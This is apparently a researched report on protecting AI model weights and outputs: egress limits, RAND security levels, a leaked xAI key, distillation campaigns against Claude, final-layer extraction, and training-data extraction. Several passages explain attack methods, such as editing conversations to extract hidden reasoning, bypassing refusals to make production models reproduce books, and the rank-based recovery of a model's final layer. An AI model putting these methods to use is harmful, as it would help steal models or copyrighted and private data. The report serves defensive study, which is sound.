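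Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it had put in place preliminary egress controls, which limit how fast data can leave the systems holding its model weights. If its systems detect unusual outgoing traffic that might be a theft, they can block it. Anthropic eventually wants the limits to be so low that a thief would find it very hard to copy out the weights before someone noticed, even with much of the company's network compromised. Setting the limits also forced the company to work out what data was leaving its systems, which improved its detection. The announcement gives no figures, so outsiders can't calculate how long a theft would take.

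Limiting outbound data to protect model weights is difficult mainly because legitimate traffic is so large. Brown and colleagues assume a service that sends ten pages of text a day to each of 100 million users. That is 24 trillion bits a day, so the service would send out as much data as their 1.8-trillion-parameter model contains (28.8 trillion bits) every 29 hours. To defend against state hackers, RAND suggests capping outbound data at 5% of the size of the weights per year, which this service would reach in about an hour and a half. To stay within the cap, the company would have to divide its users among about 6,000 separate installations, each with its own copy of the model.

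RAND's experts disagreed sharply about rate limits. Some thought them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very damaging to legitimate use. Each side could be right about different systems, which may explain the disagreement. A checkpoint store needs to send very little data outside the company, so a tight cap there would barely disrupt work. On busy public serving machines, a cap loose enough for customers will stop someone from copying the files at full speed but won't stop slow leakage.

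Compressing the answers could make tighter caps on outgoing data practical, because text compresses much better than weights. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* also suggests having the most capable model answer only very short questions from a weaker model, which would write the full reply for the customer. Customers would have to accept any loss of quality.

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends that a serving machine send messages only in reply to incoming requests, so that an intruder on the machine can't simply upload files to an outside address. A thief with stolen inference keys could still send those requests, so the paper combines this rule with user identity checks and traffic monitoring.

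### Approvals, verified hardware and narrow interfaces

Anthropic also requires two people to authorise access to its weights. This stops a thief who has stolen one credential, but not one who has stolen two, as at LiteLLM, unless approval requires a physical device. To defend against state hackers, RAND also recommends a delay of at least 24 hours before a change to the code that handles the weights takes effect. The delay gives other staff time to block a change that a thief has proposed and approved overnight using several employees' devices.

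Two-person approval works when people request access to model weights, but not for serving machines and training jobs, which read the weights all day. Because these routine reads don't require approval, a thief with a credential from one of those machines or jobs can also read the weights without approval.

Someone who steals a storage credential can download encrypted weights but can't read them if only verified hardware running an approved program can get the decryption key. The processor has a built-in private key, which it uses to sign a statement identifying the program it loads. A key service checks the signature, compares the program with an approved list, and sends the decryption key in a form that only that processor can use. The scheme fails if the stolen credential also lets the thief change the approved list, because the thief can then add a program that saves the decrypted weights.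 Changes to the list therefore need approval from two people.

RAND's experts agreed overwhelmingly that this technique, called confidential computing, is important, although it wasn't ready for production in mid-2024. Some gaps remained in March 2026. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for defence against the most capable states, reports that Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on the host computer's processor to isolate memory and verify code. Chip makers also exclude physical attacks from the threats they design for, and current products can't stop an intruder from combining several permitted operations to get data out. The lack of physical protection matters much less when the attacker starts with a leaked credential, because a stranger who found a token on GitHub probably can't open up the server.

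An interface that only accepts and returns text keeps a thief with an inference key from reading the weight files. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, recommends a narrow, hardened interface for every application that uses a model. The interface doesn't protect the weights from a thief with an administrator's credential for the machine behind it, because an administrator can read the files directly.

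Researchers often need more than text from a model, and a seemingly harmless feature can undo an interface's protection. RAND's example is a function that reads out a single weight, which someone can call repeatedly until they have all of them. Popular tools for debugging and studying models also need full access to the weights, so they don't work with any of the interfaces RAND recommends. A company that adopts these interfaces will have to rebuild some of its tools or move the work that uses them to an isolated network.

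### The five security levels

RAND's 2024 report groups such measures into five security levels (SLs). Each level includes the measures from the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access control, multifactor login, access logs |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Weights only on servers, physical security keys for login |
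| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | A few central copies, narrow interfaces, approval by several people |
| SL4 | Leading state groups in their standard operations | Egress limits in hardware, confidential computing |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | A completely isolated network for weights, except in production |

RAND's report lists nine categories of attack. One is credential theft, which covers four routes: tricking staff, guessing passwords, using exposed credentials, and using existing access to get more. An attack chain that begins with a leaked key uses the last two. RAND is particularly worried about emergency and compliance accounts, which may give someone in operations or the legal department access to every encryption key. Because such an account can bypass most of the controls described here, a company should work out what it can access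 before checking other accounts.

For leaked credentials, the most important step is from SL2 to SL3. RAND designed SL3 partly around insiders, who already have valid credentials, so its measures also help against a thief who has stolen them. At SL3, the outside team that tests the defences gets an employee's credentials. A company at SL2 has made its staff's logins harder to steal, but it may still lose a model to someone who steals one.

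The levels have been in use since 2024. RAND's follow-up report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), renames them WSL1 to WSL5 and adds a separate scale for the techniques behind a model. It suggests that a company might reasonably choose the fourth level for its weights and only the second for its techniques.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that the company had more than 100 security controls in place, including its egress limits, two-person authorisation, and a rule that staff computers run only approved programs. AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) is a level on Anthropic's own scale, so the company isn't claiming to have reached RAND's SL3, though both are meant to stop organised criminals. Anthropic expected the first version to be imperfect and still wanted better protection against sophisticated insiders.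 This is the company's own account, so it is better evidence of which controls exist than of how well they would work.

Laboratory staff have also helped plan for SL5. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, described a group of about 40 people that hoped to give American laboratories the option of SL5 within three years. By March 2026 the group had 100 people on its technical side and had published the draft standard. The draft thanks the security chief of OpenAI and the deputy security chief of Anthropic for their contributions, but adds that contributors don't necessarily endorse it. Their contributions therefore don't show that either company has adopted SL5.

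### Whether the highest levels are worth the cost

In 2024 RAND wrote that SL5 was not yet possible, and it thought that ready-made products and standard practice couldn't protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. Its experts largely agreed about the lowest two levels but disagreed widely about the highest two. Some thought SL3 would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

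In their draft standard, Thiergart and colleagues assume an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. They propose a network with no outside connections, divided so that every machine that handles protected weights is in a "weight enclave". Each enclave is in a single building and runs only signed code, and hardware limits how much data can leave it. Staff have to move anything over that limit on encrypted storage devices.

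This might make it impossible to train one model across several sites. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that the sites could exchange updates on physical media once a day, but call the idea speculative. To reduce outgoing data, they would remove a model's reasoning from its answers before they leave the enclave. The most capable model could also plan experiments inside the enclave, and less capable models outside could run them.

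They acknowledge that the cap works only if the model is much larger than the output it has to send. A busy public service sends too much output to meet that condition, as the earlier arithmetic showed, but their main example is a laboratory that uses its best model mostly for its own research. SL5 is therefore more plausible for a model that a company keeps to itself than for one it sells to millions of people.

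The restrictions would affect researchers' daily work. Someone would have to test and sign each new program before it could run near the weights, and staff couldn't bring phones or other wireless devices into the secure areas. Thiergart and colleagues also doubt that private companies can vet their employees well enough without government help.

Supporters of an early start argue that secure buildings and suitable chips take years to produce, so a company that waits until it needs them will be too late. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by Nevo, who also led the 2024 RAND report, calls for a national effort to reach SL5. Thiergart's group wants laboratories only to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. That would postpone much of the disruption to research, but laboratories would still have to pay for the buildings and hardware in advance and might never use the protection.

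More recent interviews by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest that experts disagree mostly about whether the benefit of strong security justifies its cost for a particular organisation. Those who wanted strong security generally accepted that it would be expensive, and those who stressed the expense generally accepted the need. These experts were discussing how to protect techniques, which are in people's heads and conversations as well as in files. Protecting weights alone should disrupt daily work less.

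The value of the weights also falls with time. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that, from 2012 to 2023, better methods halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. If that continued, a rival who took two and a half years to copy out a model could by then train an equally good one with about 7% of the original computing. An egress limit that slows a theft that much removes most of the benefit of stealing the weights, even if the thief eventually gets every file.

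However, the rival could do this only if it knew the better methods. If it learned them from a laboratory's staff, perhaps in a half-hour conversation, it could train its own model without stealing any weights. A laboratory that spends its whole security budget on isolating the weights would not prevent this.

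## Limiting what stolen query access reveals about a model

A rival can also learn from a model without accessing its files, by sending it prompts and studying the answers. Any company that sells access to a model lets its customers do this. The harm from a stolen inference API key therefore depends on what the key gives the thief that an ordinary account wouldn't.

### What a stolen key adds to a paid account

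If anyone can buy access to the model, a stolen key mostly saves the thief money at the key owner's expense, because paying customers get the same answers. The savings matter to someone who needs many answers, since 150 million would cost $1.5 million at one cent each. A large customer's key may also have higher usage limits than a new account.

The thief's requests also appear to come from the key's owner. Anthropic doesn't sell access to its Claude models in China, but a user there with an American company's key looks like that company. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who stole a victim's AI keys and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. Tracing the key would have led an investigator to the victim first.

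A key to private models gives an attacker much more, because nobody can buy access to those. In 2025 an employee of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published such a key on GitHub. GitGuardian found that it gave access to at least 60 private or fine-tuned models, according to the security news site KrebsOnSecurity (2025). Besides the public versions of Grok, xAI's chatbot, the key gave access to an unreleased version, a development version, and models called "tweet-rejector" and "grok-spacex-2024-11-04". GitGuardian's Eric Fourrier thought that xAI had fine-tuned some of the models on data from SpaceX and Tesla. A competitor would learn something about xAI's plans from the model names alone.

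GitGuardian alerted the employee on 2 March. The key still worked on 30 April, when GitGuardian contacted xAI's security team, which told GitGuardian to use the company's bug bounty programme. The repository disappeared from GitHub a few hours later, but KrebsOnSecurity doesn't report when xAI revoked the key.

No one has publicly reported misuse of the key, and neither xAI nor the employee commented. The case therefore stays at "tested" on the five-grade scale, and only evidence from xAI's logs could raise it. The published findings show only that the key could send queries. They don't support the suggestion by GitGuardian's marketing chief that an attacker could have altered the models or planted code in xAI's software.

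### What distillation copies

A thief who wants to keep a model's abilities after the key stops working can distil it. The thief sends the model (the teacher) a large set of prompts, saves the answers, and trains another model (the student) to produce them. For each answer, the student's error is

−Σ ln p(yₜ),

where yₜ is the teacher's t-th token and p(yₜ) is the probability the student gave that token after reading the prompt and the tokens before it. A token to which the student gave a 10% chance adds 2.3 to the error, while one at 90% adds only 0.1. Training changes the student's weights to reduce the total, so the student becomes more likely to write what the teacher would have written.

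The student model behaves similarly to the teacher but has its own weights, and it can differ in size and design. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) notes that the result depends partly on how many answers the distiller collects and how much computing power it has for training. The teacher's safeguards usually don't carry over, presumably because distillers have no reason to collect refusals.

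Distillers particularly want reasoning traces, the intermediate steps a model writes before its answer. A trace shows the student model how to reach an answer, which it would otherwise have to work out itself, and it may be able to use the same method on other problems. Anthropic's own research found that a distilled model can help with dangerous work in biology or hacking even when the collected exchanges contain little about either.

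Distillation is an ordinary technique. Black Forest Labs used it to make smaller versions of its own image generator, and OpenAI offers customers tools for it, according to the American think tank CNAS (2026). A provider can't ban distillation prompts outright, because many look exactly like normal requests.

### The campaigns against Claude

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of distilling Claude without permission. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes over 150,000 exchanges (a prompt and its answer) to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 13 million to MiniMax, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts in all. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

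Anthropic's September report covers seven Chinese companies and gives much larger numbers.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Accounts Anthropic counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Nearly 5,000 in one of two main groups |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 5,380 in one ten-day operation |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | No figure |
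| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 273 in one ten-day operation |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | More than 1,500 |

There is no count for the other two companies. SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude, so it didn't need a key or an account. MiniMax used a shell company to set up a service that resells access to American models, and Anthropic infers that the service's purpose was to collect the exchanges.

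Some of the traffic came from Moonshot customers who thought they were using its Kimi model. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 of their requests to Anthropic in ten days, mostly to Claude Opus, and presented Claude's answers as Kimi's. One engineer's requests contained live credentials from several large Chinese companies, so Anthropic received those credentials without the engineer's knowledge.

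The counts come from Anthropic, which competes with these companies and has used the campaigns to argue for limits on chip exports to China. It attributes the campaigns using network addresses, request details and payment patterns that outsiders can't examine. The rise since February may reflect better detection as well as more copying.

OpenAI found a similar campaign that had been trying to extract its models' hidden reasoning since early July. *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published by OpenAI on 30 September, explains that the operators manipulated the models through ordinary interactions and did not break OpenAI's encryption or get into a database.

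The American government supports the accusations too. A joint advisory on industrial-scale distillation from the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) names six companies and calls distillation the core of their development strategy. The agencies infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which show how much the companies collected but not how good their models would have been without distillation. The advisory also lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, although Anthropic did not release that model until late September 2025.

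### Fraudulent accounts or stolen keys?

Companies have gained access to Anthropic's models through both fraudulent accounts and stolen API keys, but the evidence for fraudulent accounts is much stronger. Anthropic's February report doesn't mention stolen keys. Its September report says that the proxy services these companies rely on, known as "transfer stations", create thousands of accounts with false identities and stolen payment cards, and often also use API keys stolen from legitimate companies. Anthropic doesn't say how many exchanges went through stolen keys, and where it gives figures for a particular campaign, it counts accounts.

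The agencies' summary lists direct access to the providers' interfaces, cloud platforms, resellers, transfer stations and premium subscriptions shared among developers. It doesn't mention stolen keys either. The campaigns could probably have continued without them, since distillers could replace a lost key with another account.

This means that a Chinese laboratory may be among the eventual users of a leaked key. Transfer stations buy from the same sort of market as LLMjacking, and the key's owner will see the same unexplained bill. All the campaigns in the September report targeted models on general sale, so they are not evidence that anyone has distilled a private model through a leaked key.

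### What the output scores reveal

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) showed that a model's answers can also reveal some of its weights. The method relies on the last step of the model's calculation.

Before choosing a token, the model computes a hidden vector h of d numbers. It multiplies h by a matrix W, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary, to get a list of scores, z = Wh. It then converts these scores to probabilities. The vocabulary is much larger than d. Meta's early Llama models, for example, had a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a d between 4,096 and 8,192.

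Suppose that a tiny model has d = 2 and a vocabulary of five tokens, and that the rows of W are (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1), (2, 1) and (1, −1). Three prompts might give these results:

| Hidden vector | Scores for the five tokens |
|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 3, 1, 4, 7, 2 |
| (1, 2) | 1, 2, 3, 4, −1 |
| (5, 0) | 5, 0, 5, 10, 5 |

An outsider sees only the scores. The five scores in a list could vary independently, but the last list is exactly twice the first minus the second, and every other list this model can produce is also a mixture of the first two. All the lists therefore lie on a plane in five-dimensional space, so the outsider can conclude that d is 2. In a real model, rounding errors push the lists slightly off the plane, but these errors are usually small enough to distinguish from an extra dimension.

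The plane also reveals W, but only up to an unknown linear change. For any invertible d × d matrix G,

(WG)(G⁻¹h) = Wh,

so a model with the final layer WG and hidden vectors G⁻¹h would give identical scores. In the example, doubling the first column of W and halving the first number in every hidden vector changes nothing that an outsider can see.

Carlini and colleagues checked the method on six open models whose true d they knew. Their estimates were off by at most one for five of them. For the smallest, GPT-2 Small, they got 757 instead of 768, and found that the model used only 757 dimensions. With OpenAI's permission, they then tried the method on five of its commercial models.

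| OpenAI model | d | Cost to find d | Cost to recover the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five values of d were correct. To protect the other models, the team recovered the layer itself only for ada and babbage, and deleted the data afterwards.

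These prices no longer apply. The attack was cheap because the interfaces returned the probabilities of the most likely tokens and also let callers raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens. After the researchers warned them, OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to prevent the attack or make it more expensive. Finlayson and colleagues had independently found the same weakness. NIST was still citing the result in 2025.

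### Why this doesn't recover the whole model

The final layer is a small part of a large model. In the 7-billion-parameter Llama model, W contains 32,000 × 4,096 parameters, or about 131 million, which is 2% of the total. In the 65-billion-parameter version, the share is 0.4%. Knowing d helps a competitor estimate a model's size, but Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences of learning the layer.

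The method stops there because it relies on a simple multiplication that turns the hidden vector into scores. Earlier layers apply nonlinear operations, so their outputs don't lie on a flat plane that an outsider can measure. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack to those layers. Older attacks have recovered complete networks, but only small ones with a simpler design.

Different weights can also produce the same answers. Reordering the units inside a layer, with matching changes to the layers around it, leaves a model's behaviour unchanged, so no number of queries could reveal the original order. An equivalent model might be enough for a thief, but the proof that NIST cites shows that extracting even an equivalent model is impractical in general.

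Distillation avoids the problem by aiming only for similar behaviour. Alibaba's 151 million exchanges with Claude may have made its Qwen models much better at programming, but they would not have revealed Claude's weights. Someone who copies the weight files gets the exact model, including abilities that no distiller thought to ask about.

### Defences and what they cost honest users

The defences work against different attackers, and most have a price for ordinary customers.

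| Defence | One stolen key to a private model | Distillation through many accounts | Final-layer recovery | Cost to honest users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding scores | Little help | Little help | Strong | Less control over answers |
| Hiding reasoning | Some help | Some help | None | Agents are harder to check |
| Limits per key | Strong | Weak | Strong against one key | Interrupted large jobs |
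| Detecting coordinated use | Weak | Probably the best available | Some help | Mistaken bans, less privacy |
| Watermarking answers | Evidence afterwards | Evidence afterwards | None | Possible loss of quality |
| Tying keys to networks | Strong | None | Only if the key is stolen | Trouble with changing addresses |

A provider can stop returning probabilities, stop letting callers adjust scores, or forbid using both in one request. Carlini and colleagues found their attack about ten times cheaper with both features than with only one, so forbidding the combination helps but may not be enough. Developers use score adjustments for purposes such as keeping a model's answers to a required format. A provider could meet part of that need by letting them list banned tokens instead, which would still prevent the attack. Adding enough noise to the scores also prevents it, but makes the scores less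 useful to everyone. These measures do little against distillation, which needs only the model's text.

**Hiding reasoning.** Claude now summarises its reasoning, and Anthropic has made it harder for new accounts to edit a conversation in ways that get the model to reveal the original reasoning. *Combatting adversarial distillation*, which OpenAI published on 20 November, describes a similar approach as part of the company's layered defences. OpenAI's interface drops earlier reasoning if someone edits the messages before it, and a classifier checks for reasoning that leaks through an agent's requests to other programs. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O’Shei, 2026) reports that, in OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to extract protected reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time on GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time on GPT-6.2 Astra.

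Even a 0.2% success rate may be enough for a patient attacker. Anthropic describes a laboratory that tried more than 12,000 different requests to see which would extract Claude's reasoning, then used the successful techniques in a larger campaign. At that rate, 12,000 requests would include 24 that worked, and the laboratory could reuse each one until the provider noticed.

It is also unclear how much hiding its reasoning protects a model. In OpenAI's tests, students trained on exact traces did better at coding and defensive security than students trained on summaries, even after some reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model practises problems and is rewarded for good results. But in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) got equivalent improvements in reasoning from full hidden traces and from data that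 is easy to get through current interfaces. OpenAI used only light reinforcement learning, so the students trained on summaries may not have had enough practice to catch up. A distiller with plenty of computing power would presumably use more, so the result from Javaheri and colleagues is safer to plan around.

O'Shei objects that customers pay for the reasoning and need it to supervise agents, because it often contains the first sign that an agent is going wrong. Losing access to the full traces is a serious drawback for a company that lets agents change files or spend money. A provider could reduce this problem by giving full traces to customers whose identity it has checked, but their keys would then be more valuable to a thief.

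**Limits per key** work well when the thief has only one key. If xAI had limited its leaked key to 1,000 requests a day, a stranger could have collected at most 59,000 answers between 2 March and 30 April. That might still have been enough to copy a narrow skill. Finding d for one of the gpt-3.5 models needed up to 40 million queries, which could have taken more than a century at that rate.

Distillers avoid per-account limits by using more accounts. Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or about 860 exchanges per account. A busy programmer with a coding agent could easily exceed that, so a limit low enough to stop Alibaba would have stopped many honest customers too.

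**Detecting coordinated use.** A provider can instead look for accounts that behave alike. Anthropic found DeepSeek accounts with identical patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. Alibaba added the same fixed instruction to each request to make Claude write out its reasoning. Thousands of near-identical requests from hundreds of accounts look suspicious, even if each one might look innocent on its own. The agencies recommend checking for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance. Javaheri and colleagues suggest that defences covering whole batches of requests could work better than protecting answers one at a time.

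In October, Anthropic announced early evidence that its newer methods had cut the data distillers harvest by around 90 to 99% (*Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks*, 2026). Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes a matching drop in reasoning tokens, by a factor of 10 to 100. But Anthropic can only count the distillation it detects, so the measured harvest would also fall if distillers learned to avoid detection. Some distillers will move to easier targets. Zhipu gave up on copying hacking skills from Claude Fable, which had strict safeguards, and its staff switched to an older Claude model and another American company's best model because they thought those were less well protected.

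A stolen key makes this kind of detection harder, because the traffic comes from a real company with a normal payment history. The provider has to notice that the company's use has changed. It may then block the account, which cuts off the victim as well as the thief. Honest customers may also have to prove their identity, and the provider has to examine more of their traffic, which conflicts with promises not to store it.

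The agencies recommend subtly altering the answers sent to suspected distillers so that they are less useful for training. This is risky for customers a provider suspects by mistake, because they may never find out why their answers are slightly worse, whereas they would complain if their accounts were blocked.

**Watermarking answers.** A provider can make its model secretly favour certain tokens, leaving a statistical pattern in its text. Suppose the model favours a different half of the vocabulary at each step. Ordinary text would contain about 500 favoured tokens per 1,000, with a standard deviation of 16. A text with 600 would be more than six standard deviations above that, which is very unlikely by chance. A student model trained on enough watermarked text may pick up the pattern, which would give the provider evidence of copying. If each customer's answers had a different pattern,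 the provider might even be able to identify the stolen key.

Detecting the watermark would come too late to prevent the copying, and a distiller can weaken the watermark by having another model rewrite the answers. Watermarking also works poorly in code and short factual answers, where often only one token is right. Forcing a watermark into those answers would introduce errors for honest customers.

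**Tying keys to networks.** If xAI had accepted the leaked key only from its own network, a stranger who found it on GitHub could not have used it from elsewhere. Private models are a good place to start, since their users are mostly employees and the company's own programs. The restriction would be more of a nuisance for outside customers whose network addresses change. It does not stop someone who opens their own account, under a real or false name, because they can register their own address.

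## Estimating what a model reveals of its training data

A thief with an inference key may also be able to get some of the model's training data, because models memorise parts of it. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, distinguishes memorisation from extraction. A model has memorised a text if its weights store the text in some form. Extraction happens when the model writes the text out. People can't extract everything a model has memorised.

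Membership inference is much less useful to a thief than extraction. A thief who extracts a customer's key from a model gains a working secret, but one who uses membership inference learns only whether the developer trained the model on a key the thief already had.

### How likely an example is to come out

Researchers usually test for extraction by giving a model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage from its training data and checking whether it writes the other 50 exactly. Fifty tokens is about 37 words, and Cooper warns that much shorter matches may be coincidence, because a good model can often predict a common phrase. Keys are an exception because patterns in English don't help a model predict 20 random characters. A model that writes them correctly has almost certainly memorised them, unless they were in the prompt.

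In the simplest test for memorized text, the model gets one attempt and always picks the most likely next token. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024) found in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* that this test misses a lot of memorized text. In one example, the open model Pythia 12B got the first 36 tokens right but ranked the correct 37th token second, so it failed. With ordinary random sampling, the same model would write the whole passage in 16.2% of attempts.

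They therefore measure the probability p that a single attempt yields the example. The chance that n independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

For a chosen chance of success P, the attacker needs at least ln(1 − P)/ln(1 − p) attempts.

| p for one attempt | Attempts for a 50% chance | Attempts for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7 | 22 |
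| 0.001 | 693 | 2,302 |
| 0.00001 | 69,315 | 230,258 |

With a limit of 1,000 requests a day, a thief would need a little over two days for a 90% chance of extracting an example at p = 0.001, but 230 days at p = 0.00001. Rate limits therefore mainly protect examples that are already hard to extract. The thief also has to find the right answer among thousands of wrong ones, which is easy with credentials because the thief can try each one on the service that issued it.

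The formula applies to one particular example, but many thieves would accept any working key. If 1,000 examples each have a p of 0.001, one attempt at each gives a 63% chance of getting at least one. The thief would still need to know or guess the text that comes before each key.

### What stolen weights add

The probability p that a model produces a passage is the product of the probabilities it gives to the passage's tokens. If each of 50 tokens has a probability of 90%, p is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. Anyone with the weights and the passage can calculate p in a single run of the model. The developer has both, so it can measure values of p far too small to find by sampling.

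A thief who has only the weights can't calculate p for a key they have never seen. They can score guesses, which would work for a four-digit PIN because there are only 10,000 possibilities, but a long random key has far too many. They can also generate unlimited text, with no rate limit, output filter or account to lose, and use search methods that most commercial interfaces don't offer. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) describes using one of these search methods to get a nearly perfect copy of the first Harry Potter book from Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, given only the book's first few words.

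The thief can also retrain the model. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of Llama 3.1 405B. The base version readily reproduced books, while the version trained to follow instructions hardly did. After fine-tuning on Haruki Murakami's novels, the second version reproduced most of the memorised text from other authors' books. A chatbot that won't recite its training data may therefore still have memorised much of it.

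### Why repetition, size and private fine-tuning matter

A model can learn to predict most sentences from patterns they share with other sentences. A random key follows no pattern, so the model can only get better at predicting it by memorising it. Training on the key once usually changes the weights very little, but each repetition adds to the effect. A larger model can also store more such details.

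Earlier research cited by Liu and colleagues found that memorisation increases with repetition and model size. Hayes and colleagues add that the one-attempt test underestimates extraction most for large models and often-repeated text, which is where the risk is greatest.

Model size is a poor predictor of how much of any single text a model will reproduce, though. Cooper and colleagues measured the share of the novel *Sandman Slim* that each model would reproduce, in 50-token pieces, at least half the time. It was 0.26% for Pythia 12B and 0.12% for Llama 3.1 70B, a model nearly six times as large.

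A company that fine-tunes a model on a small private dataset often trains on the data several times, so the model repeatedly sees even a key that appears only once in the files. The private data also comes last, so little later training can overwrite what the model learned from it. People also leave more credentials in private code than in public code.

### From GPT-2 to whole books

Researchers first extracted training text from a language model, OpenAI's GPT-2, in 2021. In 2023 another team got ChatGPT to produce training data with a simple prompt that disrupted its usual chat behaviour. The team didn't have OpenAI's dataset, so it compared the output with a large collection of web text and counted only exact matches of at least 50 tokens. The longest match was just over 4,000 characters.

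More recent studies use books, partly because the text is easy to check. Cooper and colleagues tested 14 open-weight models on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection that several developers are known to have used. About every ten characters in each book, they calculated p for 50 tokens given the 50 before. They counted a passage as extracted if p was at least 0.1%.

Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6% of passages from Books3 on average, but it had memorised nearly all of George Orwell's *1984*. For the first Harry Potter book, passages with a p of at least 50% covered 43% of the text. A developer may therefore correctly report a low average extraction rate for a dataset even if the model reproduces particular documents almost in full.

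The team also ran the test on books published after Llama's training ended. Nothing in them came close to the 0.1% threshold except copyright notices and popular quotations, so the high scores for older books are very unlikely to be lucky guesses.

Companies that sell access to a model can train it to refuse some requests and can also filter its answers. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four such models in August and September 2025. They gave each model the opening of a book and repeatedly asked it to continue, and counted only nearly exact passages of at least 100 words. These are the results for the first Harry Potter book:

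| Model | Share of the book recovered | Cost of the continuation requests | Bypass needed to start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | $119.97 | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | $2.44 | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | $8.16 | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | $1.37 | Yes |

The table can't be used to rank the models' safety, because the team used different settings for each. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, but it may still have memorised the rest. Most of the team's experiments with other books recovered 10% or less of the text. All four models are now old, so the study is better evidence that safeguards can fail than of how current models behave.

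Liu and colleagues reported in 2026 that fine-tuned models reproduced up to 85–90% of a book, by the team's measure. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to turn plot summaries into full text, then gave them summaries of books that were not in the fine-tuning data.

Cooper, who co-wrote both of the earlier book studies, objects that this measure counts matches of only five words. The team also sampled 100 answers for each excerpt, producing about 100 times as much text as the book, so some short phrases would match by chance. The summaries may also have given away some of the wording. Cooper says the paper lacks the control experiments needed to measure these effects, although a version of the paper reports two controls in which chance matches were well below its results.

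The objection to the headline figure is convincing. In the tests on authors outside the fine-tuning data, the models covered 48.5% of the text on average, but only 5.6% of the covered words, or roughly 3% of the text, were in matches of 50 words or more. However, such long matches covered 68.9% of *Coraline* in the team's test of GPT-4o, and Cooper accepts that the long matches are real extraction. Fine-tuning can clearly bring out memorised text, but usually much less than 85–90% of a book.

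All these studies probably overstate the risk to a credential that appears once in a huge dataset. A famous book is likely to appear in many copies and quotations, and an attacker can easily find its opening words. The most comparable credential is a key that developers have copied onto thousands of web pages, like the WalkScore key in Common Crawl.

Exact matching suits credentials, because a key with one wrong character doesn't work. It is too strict for personal records, because a medical note with two words changed can reveal just as much. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) found substantially more extraction risk when it also counted near-matches.

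### Telling whether a text was used

The simplest membership tests measure how probable a text is under the model. This can mislead, because any model will assign a high probability to simple, predictable text. Stronger tests compare the probability with that from a reference model. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) explains that a text is merely easy to predict if both models assign it a high probability, but may have been memorised if only the tested model does.

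Researchers usually score these tests by AUC, the chance that a test ranks a random training text above a random one the model wasn't trained on. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect test scores 1.

Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 models, with up to 1 billion parameters, to measure how well the strongest membership inference tests could perform. The AUC stayed below 0.7 for models trained in the usual way, with a single pass through the data, but rose from 0.573 to 0.797 when they trained one model for ten passes. Examples from late in training also tended to be easier to detect. Both findings suggest a higher risk for private fine-tuning data, although the team trained its models from scratch rather than fine-tuning them.

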